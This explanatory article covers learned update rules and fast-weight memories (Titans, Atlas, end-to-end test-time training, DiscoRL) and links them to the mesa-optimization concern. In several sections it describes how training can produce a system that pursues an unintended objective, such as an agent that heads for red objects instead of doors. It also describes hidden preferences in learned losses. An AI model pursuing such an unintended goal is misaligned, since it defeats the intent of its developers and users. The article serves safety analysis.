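# Learned update rules in continually learning networks and the mesa-optimization concern

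## What does it mean to train a network to learn while it runs?

A learned update rule is a procedure, shaped by training, that a neural network uses to change some of its own weights while it processes input. Most networks' weights change only during training, so what they read in use has no lasting effect on them. Titans and Hope, two designs from Google Research, are recent attempts to overcome this limitation. They are also relevant to an older concern in AI safety, that training may produce a system with its own objective.

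A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In ordinary training, a developer runs the network on an example and measures the error of its output with a formula called the loss. The developer then computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the factor that scales each move is the step size. For a language model, the examples are passages of text split into small pieces called tokens, and the loss measures how badly the model predicted the next token. A further round of training, called post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The developer then freezes the weights and releases the model.

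### Two loops of learning

A network that learns while it runs continues to change some of its weights after training. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes such a system as two networks. Only training changes the weights of the slow network, which generates changes to the weights of the fast network at every step of the input. The two sets of weights are therefore called slow weights and fast weights. The update rule is the function that computes the next fast weights from the current ones and a new piece of input.

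Learning then happens in two loops. The inner loop runs inside the model as it reads a single sequence, such as a long document, and changes only the fast weights. The outer loop is ordinary training, which adjusts the slow weights over many sequences. During training, the outer loop scores the predictions the model makes after the inner loop's updates. This score is the meta-training target, and its gradient, backpropagated through the inner updates, is the meta-gradient. Adjusting the slow weights can therefore improve the score either by improving the predictions directly or by making the inner loop learn better.

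In Titans and its relatives, the fast weights form an associative memory, which stores pairs of items and returns one when given the other. For each token, the model computes three vectors (lists of numbers) by multiplying the token's own vector by three matrices of slow weights. The value holds a piece of information, the key is the label the model stores it under, and the model uses the query to look up information stored earlier. Suppose a novel introduces a lawyer's sister as Ada in chapter one and mentions "the lawyer's sister" again in chapter thirty. Very roughly, the key would encode the description, the value would encode the name, and the later mention would supply the query. Real keys and values are learned in training, so they need not match words this neatly.

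*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) uses a small neural network as the memory. The inner loop trains this network to map each key to its value by reducing the inner loss, which is the squared distance between the network's output and the value. To read the memory, the model passes a query through the network without changing its weights.

### A memory that holds one number

In the smallest possible case, the memory is a single number M, which starts at 0, and its output is M times the key. The input supplies a key and a value, both equal to 1. The inner loss is (M × key − value)², which starts at 1. Its gradient with respect to M is 2 × (M × key − value) × key, which starts at −2. With a step size of 0.25, the new M is 0 − 0.25 × (−2) = 0.5. If the same pair comes again, M moves to 0.75.

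| Update | M before | Gradient | M after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.875 | 0.0156 |

Each update halves the remaining error, so a query of 1 after two updates returns 0.75. Some papers, including *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026), put a factor of ½ in front of the loss. That halves the gradient, so the same path from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75 needs a step size of 0.5.

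M is the only fast weight here. The outer loop can learn M's starting value and the step size, and in a full model it also learns the matrices that produce keys, values and queries. Suppose the outer loop minimizes the memory's squared error after one update. If M starts at 0 and the step size is s, the update moves M to 2s, so the error is (1 − 2s)². At s = 0.25 the error is 0.25 and the meta-gradient with respect to s is −2, so a larger s would lower the error. If the outer loop's own step size is 0.05, it raises s to 0.35. One inner update then moves M to 0.7, and the error falls to 0.09. With more training, s approaches 0.5, where a single update stores the pair exactly.

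The outer loop can also get a perfect score by setting the starting value to 1. The memory then has nothing left to learn, because the slow weights already contain the answer. Which solution the outer loop finds depends on its data. If every training sequence pairs the key with 1, the right starting value is enough. If half the sequences pair it with 1 and half with −1, no starting value is right for both, but a step size of 0.5 gets either one right after one update. The outer loop therefore needs variety across sequences to produce a learner. Behrouz and colleagues make a similar distinction for Titans. They want a model that learns how to memorize what it encounters in use, without overfitting to its training data.

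The outer loop in this example evaluates the memory after one update and no later. That span is the meta-training horizon, and the score does not depend directly on what the rule does beyond it.

### Where the idea comes from

Networks with fast and slow weights date to the 1980s. In Irie and Gershman's account, Hinton and Plaut's 1987 version gave the two kinds of weight different learning rates under one training algorithm, so nothing learned how the fast weights should change. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's fast-weight networks of the early 1990s, one network learned to generate the weight changes of another. The update added the product of value and key to the memory each time, so the number M above would go to 1, then 2, then 3 as the same pair recurred. Later fast-weight networks adopted the delta rule, which adds only a correction for the remaining error. The gradient step in the example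 is equivalent to this rule. In 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues had a recurrent network learn an optimization algorithm for training other networks. Sun and colleagues' test-time training layers of 2024 made the inner gradient step explicit, using a memory that is itself a small model and trains on the text as it arrives. Titans builds on their method of computing many inner updates in parallel. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) went further with Hope, which learns its own update algorithm.

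The revival owes much to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its attention layers also compute keys, values and queries, but they store every key-value pair, so their memory grows with the text, and they compare each new query with all the stored keys. Irie and Gershman show that without the softmax, the operation that turns those comparisons into sharply peaked proportions, the layer's outputs are exactly those of a fast-weight memory under the additive rule. A fast-weight memory has a fixed size, so the computation per token stays constant as the text grows, while the total computation for attention rises with the square of the text's length. The plain additive version performs well below a full transformer, which is why so much effort has gone into better update rules.

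### The worry about optimizers inside trained networks

The safety concern arose separately. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if training, which searches for a network that scores well, finds one that runs its own search. The outer loop would then be the base optimizer, and the trained network would be a mesa-optimizer, which searches for options that score highly on an objective represented inside it, the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good results on the training examples, not one that a programmer wrote.

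Their toy case is an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door in a maze, where all the doors in training are red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either one. In a maze with blue doors and red objects elsewhere, the second agent would navigate competently to the red objects. Engineers are used to systems that lose competence in a new setting, but a system that stays competent and pursues a different goal could do a lot more harm.

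It is hard to tell whether an ordinary language model contains an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and can't be inferred from its behavior. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle without optimizing anything. Titans seems to remove the doubt, because its equations contain a loss and a gradient step that lowers it, and both keep operating after the outer loop has stopped. The inner loop reduces the memory's error in mapping keys to values, while the outer loop reduces the model's error in predicting the next token. On the face of it, then, Titans is a trained network containing an optimizer whose objective differs from the one used in training.

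These designs match the 2019 worry less closely than they seem to, however. Part of that worry concerned optimization that nobody intended, and here the engineers deliberately built in the optimizer and specified the form of its loss. Hubinger and colleagues mention a similar case, Universal Planning Networks, which are agents whose designers built gradient descent into the planning step. They also cite the work of Andrychowicz and colleagues as a sign that a network might learn the same steps without anyone building them in. In Titans, the optimizer is built in, but training sets the matrices that produce keys and values, and so determines what the memory has to store. Training also shapes how strongly each token changes the memory. If the worry applies to these designs, it has to apply through those learned parts.

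### What is in use in late 2026

The weights of leading commercial models stay frozen after deployment, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, so a user who praises an answer in a chat does not change them. The article counts this as a benefit for now, since hostile users could otherwise teach a model to be racist. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as largely static. Such models do adapt to the text in their context, and some products keep notes about a user, but these features look information up without changing the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* stresses this distinction because a developer can delete a stored document but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. There is no public sign so far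 of a released frontier model that continues to train its main weights in use.

The designs that come closest are research models. Behrouz and colleagues tested Titans at four sizes, from 170 million to 760 million parameters. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) present Hope, a variant of Titans, as a proof of concept. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) adds a phase in which Hope moves new information from its context into its parameters, and tests it on benchmarks for continual learning and long texts. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) gave an open model of 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its graded answers. The model edited the weights by reasoning about them, without gradients, and its accuracy on unseen problems rose by 6.6 points. This method changes trained weights, but it does not use an inner loop trained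 by an outer loop.

Yet a simpler relative of Titans already runs at very large scale. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, a layer that stays close to the delta rule, and released a 48-billion-parameter model that uses it. Its successor, K3, which Kimi (2026) announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than three thousand times as many as the largest Titans model. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, 69 of K3's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention. Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, has roughly three layers of a similar design, Gated DeltaNet, for every layer of full attention, as Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* reports. In both Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet, the memory is a matrix. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes them as fast-weight updates, in which the layer compares the value at each token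 with what the memory currently returns and writes in a correction. This is the one-number memory on a large scale, with extra controls on forgetting.

Whether K3 "updates its weights in use" thus depends on what counts as a weight. In fast-weight terms, the matrix counts, and an inner loop runs for every user. But the matrix normally starts from zero with each new sequence, and the 2.8 trillion trained parameters don't change during use, so the matrix carries nothing from one user's session to another's. It is also a much simpler learner than the memory in Titans, since a single matrix can represent only linear relations between keys and values, while a network of two or more layers can also represent nonlinear ones.

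## Who chooses the loss that the memory minimizes?

In Titans, the designers wrote the formula for the inner loss, and training shapes two of the quantities that go into it: the key k = xW_K and the value v = xW_V, where x is the token's vector and W_K and W_V are matrices of slow weights. The loss is

‖M(k) − v‖²

where M(k) is the memory's output for the key. In its simplest form, the inner loop takes one gradient step on this loss for each token:

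new M = old M − θ × (gradient of the loss at old M)

Here M is the whole set of fast weights, and θ is the step size, which the model computes from the token. The full rule also includes momentum and forgetting.

To save time, Titans splits the text into chunks and computes every gradient in a chunk from the memory as it stood when the chunk began. In the one-number memory with a step size of 0.25, two copies of the same pair in one chunk would each give a gradient of −2, and M would go from 0 to 1. Updating one pair at a time would take M only to 0.75. Three copies in one chunk would take M to 1.5, past the target of 1. So even in the simplest case, the inner loop descends the written loss only approximately.

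### How training fills in the target

The outer loop sets W_K and W_V beforehand, and the inner loop cannot change them while the model reads. Behrouz and colleagues call these fixed settings hyperparameters of the inner loss.

We can tell very little about what the memory will store from the squared-error formula alone. Suppose a token's vector has just two entries, 3 and 5, where the first encodes the word's topic and the second its grammatical role. If W_V passes on only the first entry, the value is 3 and the memory learns about topics; if it passes on only the second, the value is 5 and the memory learns about grammar. The code for both models contains the same squared-error loss. Real token vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and W_V can mix them in any proportion, so the outer loop can select from a vast range of targets.

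Besides the two matrices, other learned parts of Titans influence the target. The model also passes keys and values through a nonlinear function and a small convolution, which blends each of them with its neighbours in the text. In one version of Titans, the memory receives the output of an attention layer instead of the tokens themselves. This layer combines the current stretch of text with what the memory returned when the model queried it about that stretch, and the new keys and values are computed from the result. What the memory has to learn next therefore depends partly on what it already holds. Hope goes considerably further, because its memories generate their own targets.

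The inner loss is not part of the meta-training target, so the outer loop does not adjust W_V just to make that loss low. If W_V were all zeros, every value would be zero, and a memory that returned zero for every key would have a perfect inner loss, but it would not help predict the next token.

### A target the memory need not reach

In the earlier example, the one-number memory M starts at 0 and the key is 1. Now the outer loop chooses the value, w, as well as the step size, s. One update moves M to 2sw, so if good predictions require the memory to return 3 after that update, any w and s with 2sw = 3 will work.

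| Step size s | Value w | M after one update | Inner loss after | Outer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

With a step size of 0.25, one update moves the memory only halfway to its target, so the outer loop can compensate by setting the target to 6. The prediction is then perfect after the update, although the inner loss is still 9. Setting the target to the correct answer, 3, gives a lower inner loss but a worse prediction. If the pair came up a second time, the memory with the target of 6 would move on to 4.5, but an outer loop that scored only the first update would not penalize this error.

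The written loss therefore determines the direction of each update but not where the memory should end up. Researchers have tested how far trained models use this freedom by making the inner loop ascend its loss instead of descending it.

The meta-gradient shows how a hand-written loss comes to serve a purpose that isn't written into it. *Optimization Encoders* (van Herten, Ben Haddou and colleagues, 2026) splits the outer loop's gradient into a slow weight's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through the inner updates. In Titans, the queries that read the memory come from a separate matrix, so W_K and W_V affect what is read out only through the inner updates. Some training methods drop the indirect part to save computation. With such a method, W_K and W_V would get no training signal and would stay close to their random starting values.

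van Herten and colleagues work with networks that represent an image or a three-dimensional shape as a function from positions to values, such as colours. Their inner loop changes a compact code for each image, and leaves the network's weights alone. It takes a few gradient steps to make the code reproduce the image. The outer loop can then score the code on something else, such as classifying the image or dividing it into labelled regions. The labels are available only in training. In use, the inner loop still does nothing but reduce reconstruction error, yet it arrives at codes that suit the labelling task. Titans has the same structure, with key-value storage inside and next-token prediction outside.

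### Changing the formula by hand

Squared error is a convention that designers can replace. In *It's All Connected*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) introduce Miras, a framework that describes a memory by four choices: its structure, its inner loss, how it retains old information, and its optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into updates). They found that almost all the existing designs they sorted this way used one of two inner losses, either squared error or the dot product of the memory's output and the value, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction.

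The dot product is an odd objective because no output is best. A memory can always improve its score by producing a larger output in the right direction, which is why the one-number memory kept growing under the additive rule of the early 1990s. One can describe the same arithmetic in that rule as gradient descent on a loss or as adding up products. Being able to write down an inner loss for a network is therefore weak evidence that the network has a goal in any interesting sense.

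Miras also offers alternatives to both. One raises the error to a power p instead of squaring it. When p is 1, the update depends on the sign of the error but not its size. Another model, Yaad, uses a version of the Huber loss from statistics, which squares small errors but limits the influence of large ones. Suppose a one-number memory has an error of 10 on some token, the step size is 0.1, and the loss is half the squared error. An ordinary gradient step would move the memory by 1. With a Huber threshold of 1, the gradient can't exceed 1, so the memory moves by 0.1 and an outlier does much less damage.

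Yaad computes the threshold from the input. The designers wrote the two formulas, but training determines when the model switches between them, and so which surprises count as outliers. The designers' options are limited because the outer loop has to differentiate through the inner update. Behrouz and colleagues had to replace the abrupt sign function with a smooth approximation to keep training stable. They report that the new models outperform earlier fixed-size memories and that different choices suit different tasks.

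A related model, Atlas, changes which tokens the loss covers. Titans takes its gradient from the current token alone, although momentum carries over some effect of earlier ones. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, instead add up the squared errors over a window of recent tokens:

γ₁‖M(k₁) − v₁‖² + γ₂‖M(k₂) − v₂‖² + … + γ_c‖M(k_c) − v_c‖²

Here c is the length of the window, and each γ is a gate between 0 and 1. With a window of one token, the formula reduces to the loss in Titans. With a longer window, the model can set a token's gate near 0 to remove almost all of that token's error from the loss, or near 1 to count nearly all of it. The model computes the gates from the input using a function trained in the outer loop, so the outer loop determines which of the memory's errors count toward the loss.

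Atlas also expands each key with products of the key's own entries, which lets a memory of the same type hold more. For a single-matrix memory whose keys have d entries, the number of unrelated pairs it can store grows at most in proportion to d. With products of up to p entries, that limit grows in proportion to d to the power p. Atlas also replaces gradient descent with Muon, an optimizer from ordinary training that evens out the size of an update across different directions. On BABILong, a test of reasoning over facts scattered through long texts, Atlas reached more than 80 percent accuracy with 10 million tokens of context, an improvement on Titans.

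### Using the next token as the target

End-to-end test-time training replaces learned targets with the actual next tokens in the text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a transformer whose attention layers see only about the last 8,000 tokens. To carry information from further back, the model keeps training as it reads. It predicts each token in turn, and after about every thousand tokens it takes one gradient step on its average prediction error. The inner loss is the same next-token loss that the outer loop uses.

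The inner loop changes only the fast weights, which are the multilayer perceptrons (the feed-forward networks between attention layers) in the last quarter of the network. Changing the attention layers as well made the outer loop unstable. Each block that changes also has a second perceptron that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

The outer loop mostly contributes good starting weights. For every training sequence, it runs the inner loop from the current starting weights, scores each prediction with the weights the model had at that moment, and adjusts the starting weights to lower the average loss. It also trains the layers that stay fixed during use. An older method called dynamic evaluation also updates a model on the text it reads, but trains the model beforehand as if its weights would never change. Tandon and colleagues compared the two methods on a toy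 transformer without attention. Dynamic evaluation was only slightly better than no inner loop, while the end-to-end version came close to a model with full attention. Both used the same inner loss, so the gap came from how the model was trained beforehand.

Although the two loops share a formula, the inner step lowers the loss on text the model has just read, while the outer loop scores the model on the text that comes next. An update that overfitted the text just read would lower the inner loss and raise the outer one. The gap between the two objectives is still much narrower than in Titans, where the memory could in principle be storing almost anything.

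Tandon and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 125 million to 3 billion parameters. The largest, trained on 164 billion tokens, predicted text slightly better than a full-attention transformer of the same size, and it kept that advantage as the context grew to 128,000 tokens. It also processed an input of that length 2.7 times as fast. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two designs with fixed-size memories, performed worse relative to full attention as the text got longer.

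A smaller experiment compared inner losses in a transformer with 760 million parameters and 8,000 tokens of context. Without an inner loop, the transformer's loss was 2.827. Adding layers that learn to map keys to values lowered it to 2.818. After a simplification that made almost no difference, replacing their key-value loss with next-token prediction lowered it to 2.806. Changing the loss therefore helped more than adding the layers, though both differences are small. The key-value layers came from an earlier test-time training design, not from Titans, but Tandon and colleagues consider the two similar. A likely reason the change helped is that a key-value loss measures each layer's error on its own reconstruction task, while the gradient of the next-token loss comes from the end of the network and reflects an error in the final prediction.

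There is some disagreement about whether this kind of updating is just memorization. In the Atlas paper, Behrouz and colleagues prefer "test time memorization" to "test time training" because typically no skill carries over once the model clears its memory. Tandon and colleagues object that the key-value loss has led many people to think of the approach as memorization, when it can also be generalization. Their own model's poor recall supports them. When they hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text, full attention retrieved it 99 percent of the time and their end-to-end model 6 percent. An irrelevant string does little to help predict the next word, so keeping it does little to lower the model's loss.

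Learning during use doesn't account for all of the end-to-end model's advantage. The model already predicts better than full attention in the first thousand tokens, before it has taken an inner step. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because its starting weights need to suit only the first stretch of a long text, since later updates will handle the rest, whereas fixed weights have to suit every stretch. But the method is slower to train, taking 3.4 times as long as full attention at a context of 8,000 tokens, where most pretraining happens.

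When the model generates text, its training targets are no longer independent of it. After every thousand or so generated tokens, it takes a gradient step on them, training itself to predict what it has just written. To test whether this did any harm, the researchers gave their 3-billion-parameter models 8,000 tokens from books and had them write another 8,000. A separate language model, Qwen-3-8B, assigned a lower loss to the end-to-end model's text than to the full-attention model's, and about twenty samples that the researchers read seemed reasonable. This was a limited check on models without post-training, and it doesn't show what happens when a chatbot or an agent trains on its own long chains of reasoning.

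### When training writes the loss

At the other extreme, the outer loop can produce the loss function itself. *Meta Learning via Learned Loss* (Bechtle et al., 2019) replaces the usual loss formula with a small neural network. In a curve-fitting task, this network takes a learner's prediction and the correct answer and outputs a single number, which the learner minimizes as its loss by ordinary gradient descent. The outer loop then measures the updated learner's error with a conventional measure such as squared error, and adjusts the loss network so that later updates reduce this error more. After this meta-training, new learners start from random weights and train on the loss network's output alone.

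After meta-training on one curve, the loss network helped learners fit new curves better than squared error did. In two simulated control tasks, learners using the loss network reached 80 percent of the target performance with, on average, a fifth of the samples they needed with PPO, a standard hand-designed method for learning from rewards. The same loss network worked for learners with different numbers of layers.

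The loss network can encode preferences that appear nowhere in the learner's own task. In MountainCar, a classic control problem, a car with a weak engine often has to back up and gather speed before it can climb a steep hill. Bechtle and colleagues supplied intermediate goals during meta-training and withheld them afterwards. Cars trained on the resulting loss reached the top after a few updates, while cars whose loss network was meta-trained without the extra goals did not. The researchers added this hidden preference deliberately, and it was useful. But training on a learned loss would instill a harmful preference just as readily, and someone who looked only at the task and the learner's code would not see it.

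The outer loop also evaluated the loss over only one inner update at a time. Bechtle and colleagues found that adjusting the loss network after every inner update worked better than waiting for several. Later learners used the resulting loss for many steps in a row. It still worked in the experiments, though the problems were small and the new tasks were fairly similar to the old ones.

Reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, has taken the idea much further. In a 2020 paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, training discovers both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's page on a later paper in *Nature*, describes a large-scale version called DiscoRL. Agents usually learn to predict something their designers picked, such as how much reward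 an action will bring. DiscoRL's agents also make predictions that nobody has assigned a meaning. A neural network defines the loss for these predictions and for the agent's choice of actions, so the outer loop determines both what the agents learn to predict and how much each error counts.

This network starts out as a random update rule. Oh and colleagues used it to train a large population of agents, each in its own environment, and adjusted it with the meta-gradient of the agents' performance. They trained one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two sets of environments it had never encountered, the ProcGen games and the 3D environments of DMLab-30. They trained a second version, Disco103, on all three sets and tested both versions on the games Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The learned rules matched or beat the best hand-designed ones on several hard benchmarks, and they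 also worked for agents much larger than those in meta-training.

The researchers then had to study the trained agents to find out what the extra predictions were about. Some were about upcoming large rewards, and others were about how random the agent's own choices would soon be. With Titans, an engineer can at least read the loss and then ask what W_K and W_V have put into it. DiscoRL has no formula to read, so researchers have to find out empirically what a target means. People still defined success, since the outer loop scored the agents on the rewards they collected.

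The learners in these two systems are separate networks with their own tasks, not memories inside a language model. In the Titans family, training has so far influenced the loss less, through the values, Yaad's threshold and the gates in Atlas. In the table, "designers" marks parts that people fixed in advance, and "training" marks parts that the outer loop learned.

| Design | Form of the loss | Targets | Optimizer | Step size | Starting weights |
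|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | Designers: squared error | Training, through W_V | Designers: gradient descent with momentum | Training; varies by token | Training |
| Yaad (Miras) | Designers, with a learned threshold between two formulas | Training, through W_V | Designers: gradient descent | Training; varies by token | Training |
| Atlas | Designers: squared error over a window, with learned gates | Training, through W_V | Designers: Muon | Training; varies by token | Training |
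| End-to-end test-time training | Designers: next-token prediction error | The text, including the model's own | Designers: gradient descent in batches | Designers | Training |
| Learned loss (Bechtle and colleagues) | Training | The task's data or goals | Designers: gradient descent | Designers in most experiments | Random |
| DiscoRL | Training | Training, using rewards from the environment | Designers | Designers | Random |

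## How does the model decide what to remember and what to forget?

The inner loss sets the direction in which each token pushes the memory. How far the memory moves, and how long the change lasts, depends on three numbers that Titans computes afresh for every token. The full update takes two lines:

new M = (1 − α) × old M + S

S = η × previous S − θ × (gradient of the loss at old M)

S is the change the model writes into the memory at this token. θ is the step size, as before. η is the momentum gate, which carries part of the previous change into the current one. α is the forgetting gate, which shrinks the memory's old contents. When α is 0 they stay as they were, and when it is 1 they disappear. The slow weights compute θ, η and α from the token's vector.

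Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", by analogy with people, who tend to remember events that violate their expectations. The gradient is large when the memory's output for a key is far from the value, and zero when the output already matches it. The same analogy motivates momentum. After a surprising event, the gradient may soon fall to almost nothing while details worth keeping are still arriving. A high η keeps the memory updating through that stretch of text, and a low η stops this, for example when the subject changes.

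Surprise here means only the error on the memory's own key-value task, so a word that the whole model failed to predict may produce a small error, and a predictable word may produce a large one. The size of the update also depends on θ. In a one-number memory with a key of 1, an error of 4 gives a gradient of size 8, but if θ is 0.01, M changes by only 0.08. An error of 0.5 gives a gradient of size 1, but if θ is 0.25, M changes by 0.25, about three times as much. The outer loop can therefore train the model to store a mildly surprising token more strongly than a very surprising one.

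### The gates in a one-number memory

This example extends the one-number memory, with θ still at 0.25, by adding η = 0.5 and α = 0.1. M and S start at 0, and every token has a key and a value of 1. The last three rows show the result of the third token under different gate settings.

| Token | α | η | Gradient | S | M after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
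| 3, gates unchanged | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.275 | 1.13 |
| 3, forgetting at maximum | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 3, and no momentum | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

After two tokens M is 0.95, compared with 0.75 under the plain gradient step. Momentum also carries M past its target, to 1.13, on a third token with the same gates. If the same token kept arriving, M would settle at about 0.91, where the forgetting gate's pull towards 0 balances the gradient's push towards 1.

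If the subject changes at the third token and the model sets α to 1, M comes out at 0.275, although Behrouz and colleagues write that this setting clears the entire memory. The forgetting gate erases the old M but not S, which still includes half of the previous change. To erase the past completely, the model must also set η to 0, which reduces M to 0.025, the new token's own contribution.

Small amounts of forgetting also compound. At a constant α of 0.1, the old contents of M keep about a third of their strength after ten tokens and less than 0.003 percent after a hundred. To hold something in M across thousands of tokens, the model has to keep α very close to 0 at nearly all of them.

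### Do the gates help?

Behrouz and colleagues tested the memory module on its own, without attention, and changed one component at a time. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The other two columns give accuracy in percent.

| Version of the memory module | Perplexity | Reasoning | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 27.01 | 47.83 | 92.68 |
| Single matrix instead of a deeper network | 28.49 | 46.97 | 85.34 |
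| No convolution | 28.73 | 45.82 | 90.28 |
| No momentum | 28.98 | 45.49 | 87.12 |
| No forgetting | 29.04 | 45.11 | 85.60 |
| No persistent memory (fixed learned vectors placed before the text) | 27.63 | 46.35 | 92.49 |

Removing the forgetting gate hurt prediction and reasoning the most. On long contexts, shrinking the memory to a single matrix caused the largest drop, and removing the forgetting gate caused one nearly as large. The paper reports one figure per version and no error bars, so the order of those two means little. Forgetting can improve recall because a memory of fixed size fills up, and old entries then interfere with new ones. In a test with a number hidden in 16,000 tokens of text, the complete module scored 80.2 percent, while the test-time training layers of 2024, which have neither momentum nor a forgetting gate, scored 4.4 percent.

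The Titans paper came without code and left several design details open. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own small version and found that the memory helped, though less than the original results suggested. When the models filled in masked words in news articles, Titans got 5.5 percent right with its memory and 5.2 percent without it, while an ordinary transformer got 5.6 percent. In a film recommendation task, the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, compared with 0.45 for BERT4Rec, an established model. They attribute the remaining gap mostly to the short chunks, typically 32 to 128 tokens, that they had to use because of limited hardware.

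Their version also had a higher forecasting error than the original. On a standard set of temperature readings from an electricity transformer, the memory module had a squared error of 0.487, which beat both of their baselines but was worse than the 0.420 Behrouz and colleagues had reported. Di Nepi and colleagues attribute the gap to their lightweight implementation and to the sensitivity of Titans to its settings.

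In their last experiment, they froze everything except the memory and let its updates run for 50 passes over the data. The scores changed only in the fourth decimal place and slowly got worse with further passes. One explanation they offer is that the frozen matrices that produce keys and values stop matching the memory as it changes. The outer loop prepares the memory for a single reading, not 50, so the result is weak evidence of how well Titans holds a document. But it does count against the idea that such a model will keep improving with use.

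### What training selects the gates for

The outer loop trains the slow weights to produce gates that make the updates useful, as *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* explains. It rewards updates for helping to predict the rest of a training sequence, not for remembering as such. In the Titans experiments, these sequences were 4,000 tokens long.

Errors inside that window are a weak guide to retention over longer spans. After 4,000 tokens, an entry keeps 67 percent of its strength with a constant α of 0.0001 and 96 percent with an α of 0.00001, so either may work well enough. After 50,000 tokens, the figures are 0.7 percent and 61 percent. Only the memory with the smaller α still has much to retrieve, but a 4,000-token sequence doesn't test for that difference.

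Even within the window, recall reduces the loss only slightly. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, counted the tokens in ordinary web text that complete a rare two-token phrase from earlier in the same passage. A model can predict such a token much better if it remembers the earlier occurrence. These tokens made up 1.7 percent of the text, and by their counts only about three tokens in a thousand had the earlier occurrence more than 511 tokens back. They compared full attention with four fixed-size memories, including Kimi Delta Attention, the layer in K3. The models had almost the same loss on other tokens. On the repeated phrases, Kimi Delta Attention's loss was 0.07 higher than full attention's when the earlier occurrence was within 511 tokens, and 0.33 higher when it was further back.

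The memories could have held more. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single DeltaNet layer directly on recall, it retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 key-value pairs from a context of about 16,000 tokens. They then changed the last fifth of ordinary language training by repeating sentences within the text and giving extra weight to tokens that are easier to predict with a longer context. With the same architecture and number of training tokens, this closed the long-distance gap with a full-attention model trained the standard way, but made general prediction slightly worse. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that linear layers learn recall so much more slowly than attention that even far longer training is unlikely to let them replace attention beyond a few thousand tokens. Lindqvist and Orvieto's result suggests that changing training to emphasize long-range recall may work better than adding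 more of the same training, although their language models had only about 340 million parameters and read 4,096 tokens at a time.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied Mamba 2, which has a fixed-size memory with a learned forgetting gate, in *Stuffed Mamba*. The model learned to forget reliably only when its training sequences were longer than a threshold, which grew in proportion to the size of the memory. With shorter sequences, the memory could hold enough of the text that the model did just as well without forgetting. One model trained on 512-token sequences discarded old tokens early in training but gradually stopped doing so. In another model, some parts of the memory still held the first token at more than 99.7 percent of its strength after 8,000 tokens.

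Storing the most surprising inputs may also be wrong for the task. In *On Memory*, Laird and Clark (2025) added several kinds of memory to a model that predicts what an agent will see as it moves through a maze. The model did worse with a Titans-style memory than with no added memory on most measures of image quality. Laird and Clark suggest that the memory kept early, surprising views when the next frame depended mainly on recent ones. However, their version had no momentum, and the part they call a forget gate only scales the gradient, so the model had no direct way to discard old contents. The lack of a working forget gate could explain the result just as well.

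### An instruction that matters only later

Suppose a user begins a long session by telling an agent never to email anyone outside the company, and the agent first has reason to send such an email 50,000 tokens later. If the instruction is surprising when it arrives, the model is more likely to write it to memory. But for most of the session, remembering it barely improves next-token prediction, so the gates will preserve it only if training contained enough cases in which remembering something similar helped later.

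In *Decision Titan*, Waide and Lieck (2026) studied a small version of this problem. They trained a three-layer Titans model to imitate a perfect player of a memory game. The player receives a list of instructions, each a number from 0 to 9, waits up to 100 steps, and then has to repeat the list. The model's attention covered only five steps, so the model had to keep the list in its memory.

Some models learned the game perfectly, but they unexpectedly kept the list of instructions mainly in the momentum term, S, which Behrouz and colleagues had introduced to capture the aftermath of a surprise. Each model had four memories running in parallel, and in every successful run with momentum exactly one of them learned to keep η high, at around 0.95. In one such run α was about 0.3, so M alone would have kept 0.056 percent of an entry over the 21 updates before the model needed it, while an η of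 0.95 preserves about 34 percent of S.

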